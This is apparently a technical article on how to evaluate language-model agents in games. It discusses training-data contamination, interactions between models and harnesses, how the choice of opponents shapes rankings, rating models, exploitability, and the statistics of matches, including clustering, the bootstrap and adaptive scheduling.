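The model's training data probably includes many books and discussions about poker, so a good result may reflect recalled advice as much as reasoning about the position. This is a problem if the result is supposed to predict how the agent would handle an unfamiliar game, but not if the evaluator wants to know how well it plays poker.

Alrashed and colleagues publish TCG-Bench's game engine and one set of cards, but test models on 30 private cards so that the models can't have studied strategies for them. The prompt explains the rules and the cards, so a model still has the facts it needs.

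In a test of what prior exposure could do, training a small model, SmolLM3-3B, on 2,000 examples from games mixed with 8,000 ordinary training examples raised its win rate against an opponent with five play-outs from 16% to 30%. Some of that improvement may have come from learning the answer format, because the harness replaces badly formatted moves with random ones. Reporting how often the model followed the format before and after training would help separate this effect from any improvement in play.

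Comparing a model's scores on public and private cards isn't enough to tell whether it memorised strategies, because one set may be harder. Qwen3-235B won about 33% of games with the private cards and 19% with the public ones, against the same opponent and with the same parsing method. We would expect the opposite if it had memorised good play with the public cards, but Alrashed and colleagues found the public set harder in general. An evaluator could measure each set's difficulty with search programs not trained on text, then check whether language models do better on the public cards than that difficulty would predict.

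Private cards can also leak through the prompts. Testing a model that runs on a company's servers sends the card descriptions to that company, and they could end up in later training data. Alrashed and colleagues can replace the cards without changing the engine, which limits the damage from a leak.

Li and Huang also invented a game, ROVER Trials, in which each player has a hidden vehicle and bets on which will travel farther. GPT-5.5's features beat a simple ranking of the vehicles at all four group sizes, reducing exploitability by 8% to 34%. The model can't have read about this game, so it can't have memorised a strategy for it. But the game's structure is very close to that of Leduc hold'em, with an initial stake, two rounds of betting and a public random draw between them, so general knowledge of betting games may still have helped.

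### A small test of models and harnesses together

To find out whether a ranking depends on the harness, an evaluator can run every model with every harness. This is called a factorial design. The smallest version has two models and two harnesses. In this made-up example, each combination plays 200 matches against the same program:

| | Plain harness | Harness with memory and advice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
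| Model A | 50% | 55% | +5 |
| Model B | 42% | 62% | +20 |
| A's lead | +8 | −7 | |

Averaged over both harnesses, the models score nearly the same, at 52.5% and 52%. But A is ahead with the plain harness and B with the richer one. Switching to the richer harness raises B's score by 20 percentage points and A's by 5. Statisticians call the difference between these gains, here 15 percentage points, an interaction. If the interaction were zero, the richer harness would help both models equally, and the gap between them would be the same with either harness.

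Each win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The interaction combines four win rates, so its standard error is about 7.0 points and *z* is 2.1. We can be fairly confident that the richer harness helps B more. We can't yet be confident that the ranking reverses, because that requires both leads to be reliable, and *z* is only 1.6 for A's lead in the first column and 1.4 for B's lead in the second. Using the same seeds and seats for all four combinations would usually reduce the noise.

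*A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* reports a real experiment of this kind, with 72 matches in the board games Splendor and 7 Wonders. Every combination of model and harness played the same setups, seats and opponents. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 58.3% with both harnesses. Qwen3.8 Flash scored 33.3% with OpenCode, a general harness, and 63.9% with Qwen Code, so the leading model changed with the harness. Switching from OpenCode to Qwen Code raised Qwen's score by 30.6 percentage points more than DeepSeek's, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from −5.6 to 69.4. If that estimate is right, an experiment would need about 220 matches to have an 80% chance of a significant result.

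The effect can also depend on the game. In a second experiment with two Qwen models, the difference between their gains was 50 percentage points in Splendor and −8.3 points in 7 Wonders. An evaluator who tested harnesses in only one of these games could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

Evidence from outside games is mixed as well. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether four models followed banking rules in five harnesses, using 156 cases for each combination. Average compliance ranged only from 87.3% to 92.1% across harnesses. But one Qwen model was the most compliant of the four when a reviewer checked its answers (93.6%) and the least compliant when it had to search for the rules (82.1%). The overall test for an interaction between model and harness was suggestive but not conclusive (*p* = 0.07).

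In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), by contrast, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code ranked in the same order on AI research tasks whether they all ran in Claude Code, all ran in OpenCode, or each ran in its own harness. Each model's best score from three runs changed by at most 0.035 between these setups. This design is a good template because it tests the models in two shared harnesses as well as in their own. Claude had the advantage of its own harness in two of the three setups, but it kept the same rank in OpenCode.

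Testing every model with every harness is expensive in long games, so an evaluator might do this only for models that are close together in the ranking. If their order changes from one harness to another, the evaluator should publish a separate ranking for each harness, because an average would depend on which harnesses were tested.

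## How does the choice of opponents change the ranking?

Opponents can reorder a ranking just as a harness can, even when the evaluator plays enough matches to make luck negligible.

### A cycle of three agents

In a hypothetical poker example, agent A bluffs constantly, agent B folds unless it has a strong hand, and agent C calls almost every bet. A wins 70% of its matches against B because B keeps folding to the bluffs. B wins 70% against C because C keeps calling when B has a strong hand. C wins 70% against A because it calls the bluffs.

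If each agent plays the other two equally often, all three win half their matches. Now suppose a company enters an updated version of one agent that plays exactly like the old one. The win rates become:

| | One of each | A entered twice | B entered twice | C entered twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 57% | 43% |
| B | 50% | 43% | 50% | 57% |
| C | 50% | 57% | 43% | 50% |

Any of the three can finish first or last, depending on which one the company duplicates. More matches wouldn't settle which agent is strongest, because the answer depends on which opponents they face.

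Real leaderboards often include closely related models. Of the 39 models that Plomecka and colleagues rank in Game Arena, 14 come from OpenAI and 12 from Anthropic. If one company's models tend to play in a similar way, any agent that happens to do well against that style ranks higher.

### Four kinds of opponent

An evaluator can choose among four kinds of opponent, and each measures something different:

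| Opponent | What a good result shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Peers (other language models) | The agent beats current models | Progress over time, because the pool keeps changing |
| Anchor opponents (fixed programs of known strength) | The agent has reached a stable standard | Skill beyond the strongest program |
| Equilibrium program | The agent makes few costly moves | Wrong frequencies, and skill at exploiting weak players |
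| Best-responding opponent | The agent is hard to exploit | How much it wins from ordinary players |

Provost and colleagues use rock-paper-scissors to explain the limit of an equilibrium program. The equilibrium strategy plays each option one time in three. Against it, every option wins, loses and ties equally often, so an agent that always plays paper breaks even. The same agent would lose every round to an opponent that noticed the habit.

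Let *r*, *p* and *s* be the probabilities with which an agent plays rock, paper and scissors, and score a win as +1 and a loss as −1. An opponent that always plays paper wins *r* − *s* per round on average, one that always plays scissors wins *p* − *r*, and one that always plays rock wins *s* − *p*. The agent's exploitability is the largest of these three numbers. Here are the average results of three agents, where the peer plays rock half the time and the other options a quarter of the time each:

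| Agent | Against the peer | Against the equilibrium program | Against a best-responding opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays all three equally | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plays paper half the time, the others a quarter each | +0.06 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Always plays paper | +0.25 | 0 | −1 |

The agent that always plays paper does best of the three against the peer and worst against the best-responding opponent. All three have the same expected score against the equilibrium program.

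Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake. An expected-value mistake is a move that loses money even against a perfect opponent. A frequency mistake is a move from the equilibrium strategy that the agent makes too often or too rarely. They say their benchmark measures only expected-value mistakes, because their program doesn't adjust to its opponent.

Provost and colleagues' charts of GPT-5.3's play suggest that the second kind matters. When the opponent opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 raised again only with its very best hands and called with almost everything else. An opponent that noticed could fold most hands to the second raise and save a lot of money. The researchers consider current models "likely highly exploitable" but leave measuring exploitability for later work.

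### How exploitable are the models?

For a strategy σ, exploitability in a two-player zero-sum game is

max_τ U(τ, σ),

where U(τ, σ) is what strategy τ wins from σ on average, with seats balanced. To calculate it, an evaluator needs the agent's probabilities at every information set, which is impossible in full hold'em. Any particular opponent still gives a lower bound, since the best opponent would win at least as much.

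*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) could test models against the equilibrium strategy because it used much smaller card games and solved 27 of them exactly. Ten models played both seats of the same deals against that strategy, for a total of 1,080 matches. The five leading models roughly broke even, averaging −0.004 chips per deal (95% interval −0.24 to +0.28). The three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal.

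The models typically didn't randomise as an equilibrium strategy does, and the strongest gave the same answer almost every time. Even so, Shadarevian and colleagues estimate that a best response would gain only about 0.06 chips per deal against the top group and 0.13 against the weakest. This seems to conflict with Provost and colleagues' suspicion, but the estimate assumes the models play their other moves as the equilibrium strategy would, so it only partly measures what a best response could gain. A full best response would win at least 0.88 from the three weakest models, because the equilibrium strategy already won that much and a best response never wins less.

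Shadarevian and colleagues also tested how well models exploit their opponents. Three language models wrote complete strategies for 20 games, and the game engine ran those strategies as fixed opponents. In five solved games, the researchers scored each model's play from 0 for the worst possible response to 1 for the best. When the prompt disclosed the opponent's strategy, the three leading models tested scored between 0.98 and 1.02, with values above 1 reflecting sampling error. When the strategy was hidden, GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.71. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.53 in both conditions.

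The better models can therefore work out how to beat a flawed strategy once they know what it is. The matches don't show whether the models can discover the flaw themselves, because each match was a single deal and the models had no memory of earlier ones.

### A ladder of fixed programs

Anchor opponents let researchers compare models tested months apart. *BotzoneBench* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has a ladder of anchor opponents for each of eight games, including two-player hold'em, mahjong and DouDizhu. These opponents come from Botzone, a platform where users have submitted more than 213,000 game-playing bots. The level 0 bot makes random legal moves, and the bot at each later level typically wins 70% to 90% of its matches against the one below. A model starts at level 0 and moves up as long as it wins at least half of its decided games.

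Having models play a ladder of opponents instead of each other greatly reduces the number of pairings. A round robin of *N* models has *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairings, which grows as *N*², while a ladder of *k* levels has at most *kN*, which grows as *N*. With 39 models and six levels, the round robin has 741 pairings and the ladder has at most 234. A fortieth model would add 39 pairings to the round robin but no more than six to the ladder.

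Where enough bots exist, Li and colleagues put two or four at each level and choose bots that work differently, such as rule-based, search-based and trained ones. This multiplies the number of pairings but makes it harder for a model to move up by exploiting one bot's patterns of play.

A level is a coarse measure, though. In hold'em, GPT-5.2 stopped at level 1 with a score of 96.8%. The results table lists this as a win rate, but a model that won 96.8% of its matches would have moved up. It must be the progress score, which Li and colleagues define as twice the win rate. That makes the win rate 48.4%, consistent with 31 wins in 64 matches. One more win would have put GPT-5.2 on level 2. With 64 matches the standard error is about 6 percentage points, so an agent close to the boundary could easily end up on either side.

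The steps are also very wide in poker, where each hold'em match lasts only 20 hands. With a standard deviation of 13 big blinds a hand, an agent needs an edge of roughly 150 big blinds per 100 hands to win 70% of such matches. GPT-4 lost to GTO Wizard's program by less than that. Two agents on the same level could therefore differ by many times a professional's usual winning margin.

The ladder cannot measure how far an agent exceeds its strongest bots. Gemini 3 Pro won at least half its hold'em matches against the strongest available bots, so its result shows only that it belongs at that level or above. Li and colleagues acknowledge that Botzone has few strong public poker bots. They also warn against comparing levels between games, because level 3 in mahjong and level 3 in Reversi share only their position on the ladder.

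### One strength per agent

Most leaderboards based on matches between peers use a Bradley–Terry model. It gives each agent *i* a positive strength γ*ᵢ* and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = γ*ᵢ* / (γ*ᵢ* + γ*ⱼ*).

A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the results. On the Elo scale, the rating is R*ᵢ* = 400 log₁₀ γ*ᵢ*, and the formula becomes

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R*ᵢ* − R*ⱼ*)/400)).

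By this formula, a single step on Li and colleagues' ladder is worth anywhere from 147 points (70% wins) to 382 (90% wins).

The Bradley–Terry model is useful because it doesn't require every pair of agents to play each other. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the model multiplies the odds, (7/3) × (7/3), to get about 5.4 to 1, and predicts that A will beat C in 84% of matches. In the three-agent cycle, A beats C only 30% of the time. The model can't represent this cycle because it gives each agent a single strength. When fitted to all three pairings, it gives the agents equal strengths and predicts 50% for every pairing, which is wrong by 20 percentage points each time.

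### Game Arena's combined rating

Plomecka and colleagues fit a single strength rating per model across ten games, giving each game the same total weight. Within single games, the gap between a model and an opponent averages 235 Elo points, which corresponds to a 79% win rate for the stronger player. On the combined scale, the gap averages only 92 points, or a 63% win rate. The combined ratings therefore make typical pairings look much closer than they are within single games.

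The gaps shrink because different models are good at different games. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly identical combined ratings of 247 and 243 in the first release. In four board games (checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action), Claude Opus 5 won 54 of their matches, drew 1 and lost 13. GPT-5.6 Sol won the chess, poker and bargaining series. The four-point gap summarizes these results fairly, but it is a bad predictor for almost every individual game.

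The overall leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, comes first in chess, checkers and several other games but last of 39 in Dots and Boxes, 907 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. In Dots and Boxes, it used more than twice as many tokens per turn as any other model. It may have hit an output limit and lost games through failed calls, but Plomecka and colleagues don't report the cause.

The pool of opponents also affects the ratings. As new models joined Game Arena, Claude Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol widened from 4 points to 26, although neither submission had changed. Some of that shift may instead have occurred because Claude Opus 5's results in the word-association game no longer counted.

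Even with a fixed pool, the combined rating depends on how often a model plays close and lopsided pairings. Suppose two models are equally good at bargaining, but one is 400 points better at chess and so wins 91% of their chess games. If half of their matches are chess, it wins 70% overall, and a single rating puts it 151 points ahead. If only a tenth are chess, it wins 54% and leads by 28 points. Weighting the games equally doesn't completely remove this problem, because a pairing with more episodes still counts for more within its game.

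Plomecka and colleagues found that the choice of opponents affected ratings when they removed each model in turn and simulated its return to the pool. The simulation nearly always stopped after two episodes when the rating gap in a game was 400 points or more, while the real system had played an average of 6.9. With fewer lopsided pairings, the top three models finished 61 to 71 points below their real ratings, and GPT-5.6 Luna, near the bottom, finished 22 points above its own. Luck can't explain these differences, because no model's final rating moved by more than 2.5 points when the researchers replaced the simulated results with their expected values.

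The models' ranking is more stable than their scores. Plomecka and colleagues tried six other ways of combining the games, and at least four of the top five models stayed in the top five each time. Leaving out any one game kept the same four at the top. A reader can therefore trust the ranking of Gemini 4 Carbon over GPT-6 Luna, but the 346-point gap between them could change with another pool of opponents or set of games.

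### Fifty generated games

Shadarevian and colleagues tested the one-strength assumption on games that no model could have memorised. Their program generates two-player betting games from a seed by combining elements such as private cards, auctions, hidden positions and paid looks at the opponent's hand. In one game, the players bet in two rounds, may peek at each other's cards at the risk of paying a chip, and lose three points for each king they hold at the end.

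The program accepted 2,000 of the 12,351 games it generated, rejecting, for example, those that favoured one seat too heavily. The researchers chose 50 of the accepted games that differed as much as possible from each other. Twelve models then played 40,412 single-deal matches, paired so that the models swapped seats.

The researchers fitted a version of Bradley–Terry that uses chips instead of wins:

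margin = α*ᵢ* − α*ⱼ* + noise.

The margin is one player's gain minus the other's, so a player who wins 3 chips from an opponent has a margin of 6. GPT-6 Astra ranked first with a strength of +0.72, and Llama 3.3 70B ranked last with −2.56. The gap between them was 3.3 chips per game over all the games and 5.6, or 1.7 times as large, on the eight hardest.

The increase partly reflects how Shadarevian and colleagues defined "hardest". Their difficulty score combines five properties of a game, each weighted by how the models' strengths varied with it, so it tends to pick out games where the models differ widely in strength. They also tried selecting games without using the models' results, by taking the eight in which the best move depends most on how the rest of the deal unfolds. The gap in those games was still 5.2 chips.

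Differences in stakes between games explain more of the widening gap. Doubling every bet in a game would double the gap in chips without making the game harder. To correct for this, Shadarevian and colleagues divided each game's margins by the standard deviation of its payoffs when both sides play at random. The gap on the hardest games was then 1.35 times the overall gap, with a 95% interval from 1.23 to 1.50. About half of the apparent widening therefore came from larger swings in chips, but the rest is too large to be chance.

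Even the corrected figure gives little information about the leading models. Llama is so weak that it alone accounts for about 60% of the overall gap. The next-to-last model, Qwen 3.5, is only 1.3 chips behind GPT-6 Astra. On the eight hardest games, the top six models are too close to rank.

A single strength for each model otherwise predicts the results quite well. In 41 of the 47 pairs of models that met, the higher-ranked model did better on average, and none of the six exceptions was statistically significant. The results show no clear sign of a cycle, at least when averaged over 50 games. The ratings also predicted results against different opponents. Each additional chip of rating went with about 1.1 additional chips of margin against programs with a disclosed strategy and about 0.9 against programs with a hidden strategy, although the second estimate is very uncertain (0.24 to 1.58).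 Strengths predicted from the 50 games had a rank correlation of 0.96 with results on ten new games from the same generator.

Ranking the models by wins instead of chips changed the order more than any of these tests did. When the researchers fitted the ordinary Bradley–Terry model to wins, the new order had a rank correlation of only 0.77 with the chip ranking. The chip ranking is the fairer of the two because the prompts told the models to maximise chips.

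### Who decides a game of four?

In games with three or more players, an agent's result also depends on how its opponents treat each other. For example, a player that can no longer win can still decide which opponent wins, a situation called kingmaking.

In Cattle Trade, the four-player game of auctions and hidden offers, one player's choice can easily decide which of two others wins, even if those two play no better or worse. Suppose that only the pigs are undecided late in a game. Player A has complete sets of cows, donkeys and dogs, which score (800 + 500 + 160) × 3 = 4,380 points. Player B has the horses, goats and sheep and 4,800 points, player D has the three cheapest sets and 420 points, and player C has no complete set. A and C hold two pigs each. If C challenges A for the pigs with an offer worth nothing, A can take them with ten coins and win the game with (1,460 + 650) × 4 = 8,440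 points. If C instead offers enough to take the pigs, C finishes with 650 points and B wins.

Such effects average out only if the evaluator varies the opponents. Müller and Müller used 15 balanced line-ups for their games between language models. They also seated single models with three ordinary programs in seven combinations. Of these programs, TrackerAgent records every public event and estimates how much money each opponent has left, SetRaceAgent concentrates on completing sets, and EconomyAgent limits its spending.

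EconomyAgent also tries not to enrich an opponent that is ahead. Two copies of it at one table will both hold back the leader, so they act as allies even though they never communicate. An agent that builds an early lead could do worse against them than one that doesn't stand out until the end.

In practice, most models won more often at tables with two EconomyAgents, so that program's weakness apparently mattered more than any alliance. Tables with two TrackerAgents were the hardest, and only Gemini 3 Flash won most of its games there. But each model played four games per combination, which is far too few to rank the models for each table. Even over all seven combinations, GPT-5.4 nano won only one more game than DeepSeek v3.2 (4 of 28 versus 3 of 28), and the overall rating places DeepSeek v3.2 higher.

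That overall rating uses TrueSkill, a method for games with several players that gives each agent an average strength and an uncertainty. It updates both from the order in which players finish. Like Bradley–Terry, it cannot represent one player helping another.

The conclusions differed between the early and later versions of the benchmark. In a workshop version with six models and 33 games, Müller and Müller reported that "strategic commitment" strongly predicted success. They measured it by the size of trade offers and by how often models used the buy-right, which lets an auctioneer keep a card by paying the highest bid. In the later version, with 242 games, seven language models and the three programs, efficient and disciplined spending tracks an agent's rank more closely than the amount spent, although part of that link is automatic, as noted earlier.

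The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, since a large offer can be efficient if it wins a valuable set. But a developer who read only the first version might have told an agent to spend more, whereas the second version suggests wasting less. With averages for only six models, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 95% level, and checking several habits makes it more likely that one will pass that threshold by chance.

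The opponents also changed. Bold offers may work well against language models but poorly against a program that tracks everyone's money. To distinguish that explanation from chance, someone would have to repeat the early analysis on the later games played only by language models.

### Teams of one model

Blood on the Clocktower, a relative of Werewolf, has a good team and an evil team. Only the evil players know who their teammates are. Each day all players vote on whom to execute, and each night the Demon, who leads the evil team, kills someone. The good team wins by executing the Demon.

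Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, ran 386 games in which copies of one model played the whole good team and copies of another played the whole evil team. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was the strongest, about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6 from February. Patel says that GPT-6 Astra therefore wins about 92% of games between the two. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the same figure for a 430-point gap, so the 92% may be predicted from the ratings rather than counted from their games.

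If ten models had shared the 386 games equally, each rating would have a standard error of roughly 40 points. A 430-point gap would still be far too large to be luck, but two models 50 points apart could easily be ranked in the wrong order.

Filling a team with copies of one model avoids having to divide credit among different models, but the rating then measures how well the model cooperates with itself. In one game, copies of GPT-6 Astra played the evil team against copies of Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon pretended to be the Investigator, a good character who receives hints about who is evil, and an evil teammate privately offered to let the Demon accuse it. The good players executed the teammate, and another character's power confirmed that it had been evil. They then trusted the Demon until the evil team won. A different model in the teammate's seat might not have offered to be sacrificed.

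The deal of characters also creates luck that a whole team shares. In another game, the good team included the Saint, whose execution makes evil win. The evil team had a player who would become the new Demon if the old one died. She supported executing the real Demon, on the condition that the Saint would be next if the game continued. This clever trap was possible only because both characters were in that game. A mirrored match, which deals the same characters twice and swaps the models between the teams, would balance this luck.

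A single rating can hide whether a model is better at lying or at detecting lies, so it helps to publish results for good and evil separately. To find out how a model plays with unfamiliar teammates, an evaluator could change the model in one seat and keep every other player and character the same. One player has less influence than a whole team, so this test would need far more games to detect the same difference in skill.

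## How many matches are enough, and what counts as one observation?

An evaluator using the earlier sample-size formula has to decide what *n* counts. In Game Arena, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 played 200 poker matches against each other, using about 100 shuffled sequences of decks, each played from both sides. The matches contain 20,000 hands and roughly 103,000 model calls. The standard error is proportional to 1/√*n*, so counting calls instead of shuffled sequences would make it look about 32 times smaller without adding any information.

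The statistical unit is the smallest piece of data that is independent of the others. Evaluators can identify it by asking what they would draw anew if they reran the whole experiment. In this series, that would be the shuffles.

### Why game data come in clusters

Moves in the same match share an opponent, a history and often a mistake, such as a misread card. If *m* observations have an average correlation of ρ with each other, they give as much information about the mean as

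*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In a match with 258 decisions, a correlation of only 0.02 reduces the effective number to 42.

Hands are independent in the GTO Wizard Benchmark but not in Game Arena, where models remember earlier hands. In Game Arena, an early misjudgment of the opponent can affect the next 90 hands, so it is safer to count the whole match as one observation.

A good result in one half of a mirrored match makes a bad result in the other more likely, so treating the halves as independent makes the interval too wide. This is why the intervals shrank when Plomecka and colleagues grouped mirrored games, even though grouping related data usually widens them.

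In the more usual case, the interval can become much wider. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* describes a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where the correct standard error was three times the one that treated every question as independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. When standard errors are that much too small, a nominal 95% interval contains the true value only 57% to 76% of the time.

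The unit of observation also depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. *LocusRL* compared two versions of a Qwen-based Connect Four player over 180 games each, and one version's win rate was 5.6 percentage points lower. The games came from three training runs, and the whole deficit came from one of them. In seven more runs, with 180 games per version in each, the difference ranged from −17 to +17 points and averaged −0.24. A game is a reasonable unit for comparing two finished models, but when comparing two training methods, each training run is one observation, so the original experiment had three.

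### New seeds or more repeats

If an evaluator plays S seeds R times each, the earlier split of the variance into A (between seeds) and B (within a seed) gives

Var(mean) = A/S + B/(SR).

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* works out a convenient case. If the agent's chance of winning varies evenly from 0 to 1 across seeds, A is 1/12 and B is 1/6. The table applies those values to 25 seeds and compares repeats with spending the same number of games on new seeds:

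| Games | Standard error with repeats of 25 seeds | Standard error with a new seed for every game |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10.0 points | 10.0 points |
| 50 | 8.2 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| 250 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| 2,500 | 5.8 | 1.0 |

Repeating games on the same 25 seeds cannot bring the error below 5.8 percentage points, because the choice of seeds alone contributes that much. Playing one game on each of 100 seeds gives a smaller error than playing 2,500 games on 25 seeds.

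For any fixed total of N = SR games, the variance is (AR + B)/N, which is smallest when each seed is played once (R = 1). *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) derives the same rule for coding tests, with problem variants in place of seeds. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), which tests planning with incomplete information, planned a less efficient design of 300 seeds with three repeats each. Its main comparison then used 40 seeds without repeats, which makes the intervals at least 2.7 times as wide as planned, mostly because there were fewer seeds.

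The possible benefit of repeats depends on the intraclass correlation, A/(A + B), the share of the variance that lies between seeds or tasks. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured it for several models on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants, and reported values from 0.304 to 0.774 in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*. Unlimited repeats would reduce the variance by a factor of 3.3 at the low end and only 1.3 at the high end. On coding problems, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that repetition could improve precision by a factor of at most 1.05 to 1.71, depending on the model.

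B is probably larger in games, because the opponent's choices vary as well as the agent's. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) notes that about five repeats stabilise the results of ordinary question tests and argues that strategic play needs more. That is a good reason to play more games, but each game can still use a new seed.

An evaluator needs at least two plays of some seeds to measure B, so *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* recommends a pilot with two or three repeats and then spending the rest of the budget on new problems. Repeats also make sense when the question is about a fixed set of tasks, because then only the variation in the model's answers matters, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains.

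*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates how many complete runs through a fixed set of tasks each agent needs. At the median spread between runs, detecting a difference of 2 percentage points takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting 1 point takes 36. Those runs could show that one agent is better at these tasks, but not that it would be better at new ones.

### Matches that repeat themselves

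If a game has no chance events and both players always choose the same move in the same position, every match with the same seat order is identical. A hundred matches, 50 in each seat order, contain only two different games. An evaluator who counts them as 100 observations might report a win rate of 100% with a standard error of zero. *Instrumenting Failure* withheld some of its belief scores for this reason.

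The Connect Four results in *LocusRL* may have a milder version of this problem. In three of the seven later training runs, both versions won the same number of games. With 180 independent games each, equal totals should occur only about 4% of the time, so three in seven would be very surprising. Either many games were near copies of each other or the two versions hardly differed after training.

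Evaluators can easily check for duplicate matches by comparing the recorded moves. If there are many duplicates, they can start matches from different, randomly chosen positions and have each position played from both sides. Small differences between servers may also change a few moves at temperature 0, but they are accidental and may not recur on other hardware.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't solve the noise problem either. In a simplified example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, an agent at temperature 0 might always win the seeds it wins 60% of the time at normal temperature, and always lose the seeds it wins 40% of the time. The variance within seeds disappears, but the variance between seeds triples from 1/12 to 1/4. With one game per seed, the total variance is unchanged, and repeating games on the same seeds no longer reduces any of it.

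### The cluster bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data the evaluator already has. The cluster bootstrap draws whole groups of related results:

1. Put all the matches with the same seed in one group, including both seat orders and any repeats.
2. Draw S groups at random from the S groups in the data, returning each group before the next draw. Some seeds will appear more than once and others not at all.
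3. Calculate the result of interest, such as agent 1's average lead, from the groups drawn.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of these results as the confidence interval.

For example, suppose agent 1's leads on five seeds, averaged over both seats, are 40, −10, 25, 5 and −20 big blinds. The mean is 8. One draw might select seeds 2, 5, 5, 1 and 3, whose mean is (−10 − 20 − 20 + 40 + 25)/5 = 3. The spread of many such means shows how much the result depends on which seeds the evaluator used. For a leaderboard, step 3 means refitting all the ratings.

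The evaluator shouldn't also redraw matches within each group. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Applied Nonparametric Bootstrap with Hierarchical and Correlated Data* gives the example of measurements of patients in several hospitals. The cluster bootstrap draws hospitals with replacement and keeps every patient and measurement inside them. If some hospitals were close neighbours, the region might be the right group to draw. Field and Welsh (2007) showed in *Bootstrapping clustered data* that the cluster bootstrap gives consistent estimates, which approach the right values as the data grow, under both models of clustered data they studied.

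Bootstrapping by group needs a reasonable number of groups. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) runs three episodes on each of ten seeds, averages within each seed and then bootstraps the ten averages. The seed is the right unit, but with only ten seeds a bootstrap interval is typically about 18% narrower than one from the standard small-sample formula. For its MineSweeper tasks, the paper instead calculates intervals from all 30 episodes, which could make them up to 1.7 times too narrow if episodes on the same seed have nearly identical results.

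### Moving matches to undecided pairs

On a leaderboard with many models, some pairs need far more matches than others. Plomecka and colleagues use a scheduler that assigns more episodes to pairs whose order is still uncertain. Their results up to November 2026 cover 39 models, ten games and 147,015 episodes.

For each game, the scheduler fits Bradley–Terry strengths to the finished matches. Let *d* be the estimated difference in strength between two models and V its variance. The scheduler's confidence that it has the two in the right order is

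*q* = Φ(|*d*|/√V),

where Φ converts a *z* value into a probability. Results against shared opponents count too, so *q* can be high even if the two models have played each other only a few times. A new pair starts at 0.5 and with the full target of T matches in each seat order, which is 100 in poker and 20 in most other games. Once *q* exceeds 0.95, the target falls to

T × (1 − *x*³), with *x* = 20(*q* − 0.95).

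The poker target is 78 matches at *q* = 0.98 and 48 at *q* = 0.99. If later results reduce the confidence, the target rises again and the scheduler requests more matches.

The cubic rule demands stronger evidence for stopping early than for stopping late:

| Share of the target already played | Confidence needed to stop | Corresponding *z* |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 2.9 |
| 20% | 99.6% | 2.7 |
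| 50% | 99.0% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 97.3% | 1.9 |

The rule is sensible because the scheduler checks the results repeatedly, and a lucky start could otherwise end a comparison too soon. But it is an operational choice, like the match targets, and Plomecka and colleagues describe *q* as a scheduling signal, not a calibrated probability.

The scheduler avoided 61.7% of the 384,200 episodes needed to give every scheduled pair its full number of matches, saving about $2.37 million. Pairs within 40 Elo points of each other used 95.6% of their allowance, while pairs at least 500 points apart used 15.5%. In poker, the average pair played 79 of a possible 200 matches.

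To see what the skipped matches might have changed, Plomecka and colleagues replayed the scheduler on an earlier chess tournament in which 18 models had played all 6,120 planned episodes. They shuffled the order of each pair's recorded games 200 times and had the scheduler draw games from the record. It used 1,462 episodes on average, and its ranking correlated at 0.9965 with the full tournament's ranking. Spreading the same number of episodes evenly gave a correlation of 0.9926. The scheduler also produced the same top five every time, while the even split did so 54.5% of the time.

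Some of that agreement is automatic, because the 1,462 episodes are part of the 6,120. The scheduler's ratings were no more accurate than the even split's, with typical errors of 36 and 34 Elo points respectively. The top two models were only 6.7 points apart in the full tournament, and the scheduler ranked the second-best model first in 77.5% of the replays. Chess is also a fairly easy case. In Game Arena, the best and worst models are 1,648 Elo points apart in chess and 439 in poker, so fewer poker pairs are easy to decide.

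In two team games, two copies of one model play two copies of another. The scheduler mistakenly counted each episode as four results, one for each pairing of a player with an opponent. Counting every result four times halves the apparent standard error, so a pair of models with a true confidence of about 79% appears to have 95%.

Plomecka and colleagues simulated the word-association game with both ways of counting. Among pairs with at least 95% confidence, the scheduler misordered 1.68% when it counted four results per episode and 0.26% when it correctly counted one. Counting one result also reduced the share of episodes saved from 79.6% to 69.2%, so part of the apparent efficiency came from stopping too soon. The published ratings count each episode once. The other eight games never had this problem, and the scheduler saved 61.9% of their episodes.

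### The top of the poker table

These are the leading poker ratings among 28 models, with 95% intervals from a bootstrap of whole matches:

| Model | Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 439.2 | 417.5–457.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 417.3 | 403.2–433.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 412.4 | 395.9–430.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 379.1 | 367.1–391.9 |

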